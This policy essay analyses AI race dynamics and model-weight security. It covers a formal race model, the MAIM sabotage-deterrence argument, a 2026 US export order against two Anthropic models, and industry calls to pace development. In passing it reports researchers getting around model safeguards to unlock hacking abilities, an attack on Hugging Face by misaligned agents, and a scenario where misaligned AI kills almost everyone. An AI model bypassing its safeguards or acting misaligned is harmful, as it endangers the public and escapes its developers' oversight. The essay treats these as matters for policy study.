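Both groups prefer a four-month lead with security to a one-month lead after a theft. They disagree if the theft might never have happened. Without a theft, the developer would have had a six-month lead, and security shortens it to four by delaying the model two months. Someone who wants to win gets no benefit from that delay, while someone who wants society to have more time gains two months before the model exists. Even so, the developer has two fewer months to test the model before the rival catches up. The earlier calculation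 of expected lead used only the last column, so it counted every month of delay as a loss.

Slowing both sides would suit people who want more time, and it would not reduce the lead for people who want to stay ahead. But an American law can slow only the companies subject to it.

A weight security requirement also leaves the developer free to spend its four months looking for faults in the new model or using that model to help develop the next one.

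### Why a narrow lead makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure to cut precautions in a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

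Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the gap between the best two g. The second team can win only if its safety level is more than g below the leader's. Winning is then worth just under s − g to it, where s is the leader's safety. Standing aside is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team values that success at 1 − e. The leader can afford more caution until these two amounts are equal, which gives

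s = g / e,

or total safety if g is larger than e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the second team steals the leader's weights and the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader still wins, but only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

That assumes the leader knows about the theft. If it doesn't, it keeps its safety level at 0.8, and the thief can win with a level just under 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader who is mistaken about the gap, but this result follows from their rules.

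| Case | Gap | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.4 | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Theft that both teams know about | 0.1 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Theft that only the thief knows about | 0.1 | Thief | 0.7 | 30% |
| No theft, but security costs the leader 0.1 of capability | 0.3 | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| No theft, but enmity rises to 0.8 | 0.4 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |

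Someone who cares only about who wins the race would fear an undetected theft most, because the thief would win, while someone who cares only about avoiding disaster would fear a detected theft more. Both want to prevent theft, but they would disagree about whether a developer that discovers a theft should speed up.

In this model, security that slows only the leader also raises the chance of disaster if no theft would have happened, because it narrows the leader's advantage. The model doesn't include calendar time, so it leaves out the benefit of extra months for society to prepare. People who want more time therefore have less reason to support security that slows one developer than security that slows them all.

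Officials can increase enmity by the way they justify security, because a rival told that the winner will take everything has more reason to fear losing. In the table, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 does more damage than the cost of the security. A government could therefore protect the leader's weights and still make the leader less careful by the way it talks about the race.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

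A thief also learns how good the leader's model is, and information of this kind can itself raise the risk. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these results:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose total safety and there is no disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 percent.
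- If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 42 percent.

If a team knows neither its own capability nor its rivals', cutting precautions definitely increases the danger but has only a small chance of changing who wins. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much caution it would have to give up to get ahead, and the leader has to respond. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

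A theft may also add a team that couldn't otherwise compete. In this example, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 53 percent under full information.

These results suggest that developers should keep their progress secret as well as their weights, at least when enmity is high. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Secrecy about progress would also be hard to achieve now, since developers sell their models and publish test results. They can hide a model's capability only while they keep it internal.

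The model is very simplified, with one round, one winner and no prize for second place, so it probably overstates the pressure on companies that can do well in third place. It is better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a similar logic. China steals the weights of a fictional American company's model, Agent-2, in February 2027. By October, the company has evidence that a later model is misaligned, but its Chinese rival is only about two months behind. The story then has two endings. In one, the Americans keep racing and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the date of the theft and the size of the lead, so the scenario isn't evidence that a theft would have this effect. It does illustrate how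 a theft could matter months later, when managers have to decide whether a rival is too close for them to stop.

### Deterrence that depends on being able to see

In the race model, a rival that falls behind can respond only by taking fewer precautions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a rival that can also attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

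*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no major state would let another build superintelligence first, because the state that built it could dominate the others or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project, and if all states expect this, none has much reason to try. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already roughly describes relations between the leading powers.

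They set out an example of how attacks might escalate:

1. Spies watch a developer's offices, devices and messages.
2. Covert saboteurs steal weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the same targets.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to things unrelated to AI.

An attacking state needs to be able to tell a data centre that is training a superintelligence from one that serves a chatbot. The two look much alike, and a state that couldn't distinguish them might hit the wrong one or miss the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to learn much of this by spying, and say that one unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They would like states to add inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site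 is breaking the rules.

This argument is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the rival has different options in each case. A rival that can only go faster is tempted to cut precautions when it knows it is close behind. But if the rival can stop the leader, the same knowledge may deter the leader from racing.

Weight theft doesn't fit well with the methods of sabotage. Spoiling a training run delays a dangerous project, while copying the weights lets the project continue and gives a second state the same model. The theft ends the leader's monopoly, which may be all the thief wants, but someone worried about accidents would much prefer a spoiled training run.

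### Security aimed at terrorists, not superpowers

*Superintelligence Strategy* still calls for better protection of weights, but for a different reason from Aschenbrenner's. The aim is to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and employees who might release a model out of conviction, for example because they believe that all technology should be free or that AI systems should be. SL3 is meant to stop roughly these attackers.

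Hendrycks and colleagues call protection against a superpower "implausible". They expect it to take years of extreme effort and to slow American developers badly. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many other researchers there would have trouble passing government vetting. If companies dismissed both groups, much of the talent would go abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues also think such measures would make an attack more likely.

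They worry more about the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction than about a superpower stealing it. States can deter one another, but a terrorist group may not respond to threats. They therefore want governments to agree never to release the weights of models as skilled as expert virologists, which puts them on the restrictive side of the dispute over open release.

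They would object to SL5 even if it cost nothing. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state and a sabotaged one is worth minus 50. If rivals have an 80 percent chance of sabotaging the project, the bid is worth minus 20 on average, and the state is better off not trying. If security cuts that chance to 30 percent, the average rises to 55. These values are invented, but security that blocks sabotage always makes a bid more attractive. Their paper compares such security to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

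Weight security and protection against sabotage overlap only partly. A limit on outgoing data makes a model hard to copy but doesn't protect the cooling system. Guarded storage for the weights needn't stop inspectors from checking how much computing a site has used. Isolated networks and insider-threat programmes, however, keep out both spies and saboteurs. Even the security that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend could weaken the deterrent a little, since they list extorted insiders among a rival's tools and an insider-threat programme would look for such people.

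*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence of this kind would prevent a race, but doubts that it would be stable. If projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and would have to choose between doing nothing and an act of war. The criticism is persuasive because it would apply if everyone followed the usual security advice. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that this is why states should agree not to fortify their data centres, but a state that fears theft has a strong reason to break such an agreement.

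Covert sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which gives an attacker cover, as the paper points out, but also means the victim may blame a bug and start again. To frighten its rival, a state has to let the rival know that an attack took place, and it then loses the advantage of secrecy.

People who accept most of the case for MAIM can still want SL3 everywhere, but they can't easily reconcile that case with wanting American developers to become impenetrable to China.

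### An order to keep foreigners out

In June 2026, a US government order restricted who could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, which led Anthropic to switch them off. The order did not include any requirements for how Anthropic protected the weights.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter about that model and the company's other leading model, Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees working in the United States. The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company confidentially and without publishing a general rule.

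Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

An American company reportedly prompted the order by telling senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the national security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

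Anthropic chose a general shutdown because it couldn't quickly identify its foreign users. The government had not ordered one, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

The company objected that the same capability was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also feared a precedent that might stop every frontier developer from releasing new models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. About 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order, arguing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The day after the shutdown, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 percent.

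The government retreated in stages:

| Date in June 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | Lutnick signs the letter and Anthropic disables both models |
| 16 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 | Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sues |
| 26 | Lutnick exempts certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 | The Commerce Department ends the restrictions on both models |

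The restrictions lasted 18 days, based on the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2026). Their legality remains uncertain because the department withdrew them so soon.

### Why access is different from theft

The main legal question is whether someone who sends a question to a model and reads its answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they have. Export regulations treat giving technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not in itself an export. A bill in Congress would give the department the power to regulate remote access.

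The department could have argued that access to a model is equivalent to its release, because users can extract some of the model's capability from its answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program in the United States as an export of its source code, even though programmers can laboriously work backwards from the program to something like that code.

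Giving an employee direct access to the weights, by contrast, probably does count as a release of technology. The law therefore seems better suited to controlling weights than to controlling a model's answers. But the Trump administration gave up the clearest legal basis for controlling weights when it dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

The order would have done little against a thief. A spy who had already copied the weights of Mythos 5 wouldn't have needed an account, and the letter didn't make the weights any harder to copy. Excluding foreign staff came closest to protecting the weights, since some of them might have been spies. But the exclusion applied to all foreign staff, whatever their job or nationality, and Hendrycks and colleagues had warned about the harm of losing such people. Lutnick exempted the foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks.

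The order also did not fit the reported problem, because if anyone can get around a model's safeguards, an American criminal can too. It makes more sense as an attempt to keep a capability from foreign rivals, but then it is hard to see why it covered every ally. People who favour strong protection against theft, for whatever reason, could consistently oppose the order, so the security leaders' protest is not evidence that support for guarding weights had weakened.

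### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were asking for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown itself.

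Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the danger.

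Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supported stronger protection against model theft, in addition to the measures on chips and distillation he had asked for in July. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". In his view, protecting that lead makes it possible to slow AI development.

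President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he rejected the call to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

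On this view, a two-month delay for security is as bad as a two-month delay for testing, unless the security prevents a larger loss. Officials who hold this view can readily support protections that cause little delay, but they have a reason to resist isolated networks and the other slow measures that SL5 requires.

A camp that supports security in order to win the race may still trade some of its lead for something else it wants. The administration has kept export controls on the most advanced chips, but NDTV notes that it was open to selling Nvidia's H200 to China and had held back from sanctioning Chinese companies for distillation. It had to consider China's control of rare earths, among other things.

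### How much lead would a slowdown cost?

Sacks's remark suggests that each month of American delay shortens the American lead by a month. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely. Following includes distilling American models, copying methods that Americans have already proved, and stealing secrets or weights. On these figures, following shortens China's lag by about seven months.

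If American companies finish their models on time but hold each one back for another six months of testing, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to distil it. The gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change, and could even widen. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink America's lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably wouldn't eliminate it.

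The argument for holding models back depends on weight security, because a spy can steal an unreleased model even though nobody can distil it yet. Without good protection, a six-month delay would give a thief six more months to take the model. With good protection, the United States could delay releases for safety and still keep most of its lead, so people who want caution and people who want to win could both support the delay. ChinaTalk's figures are estimates, though, and someone who distrusts them has reason to be more worried about slowing down.

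Protecting a lead over China would make an agreement with it harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China has an interest in saying this whatever Amodei proposes, but an American lead "as large as possible" does give it little reason to cooperate.

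Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks Amodei what the lead is for, in which capabilities the United States must lead, by how much, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the first country to build it will control it. Amodei can partly answer that the lead gives developers time to make the technology controllable, but this works only if they use the time that way.

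### Has any developer spent its lead on caution?

Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices because they compete for the same staff and customers.

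Zvi is less convinced in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its choice. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. If so, setting an example doesn't fully justify trying to stay in first.

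A commercial lead is different from a lead in capability. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April, it gave up sales. It could still use the model and work on the next one, so its technical lead may not have shrunk. Elon Musk, who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, made the same distinction. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

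Anthropic's six-week postponement of its latest model in November is ambiguous in the same way. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, and might be all of a lead over OpenAI. But if researchers kept using the model during those weeks, Anthropic gave up less of its technical lead than the delay suggests. OpenAI's response to the July break-in is a clearer case, because the company deactivated a research prototype and restricted its own researchers' access. But OpenAI was reacting to an incident, so its decision doesn't show how much caution a developer would choose when nothing has gone wrong.

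It would be stronger evidence if a developer stopped using its best model to build the next one while a rival was catching up. Amodei now wants a law that sets "speed limits" on companies to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Under such a law, a careful company would not have to fall behind alone. The law would also limit the pace of development, which a weight security requirement leaves to the developer.

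Outsiders would need access to the companies to know whether they were obeying the rules. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. But Zvi reports that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. The secrecy that preserves a developer's lead also makes it harder to check how the developer is using that lead.
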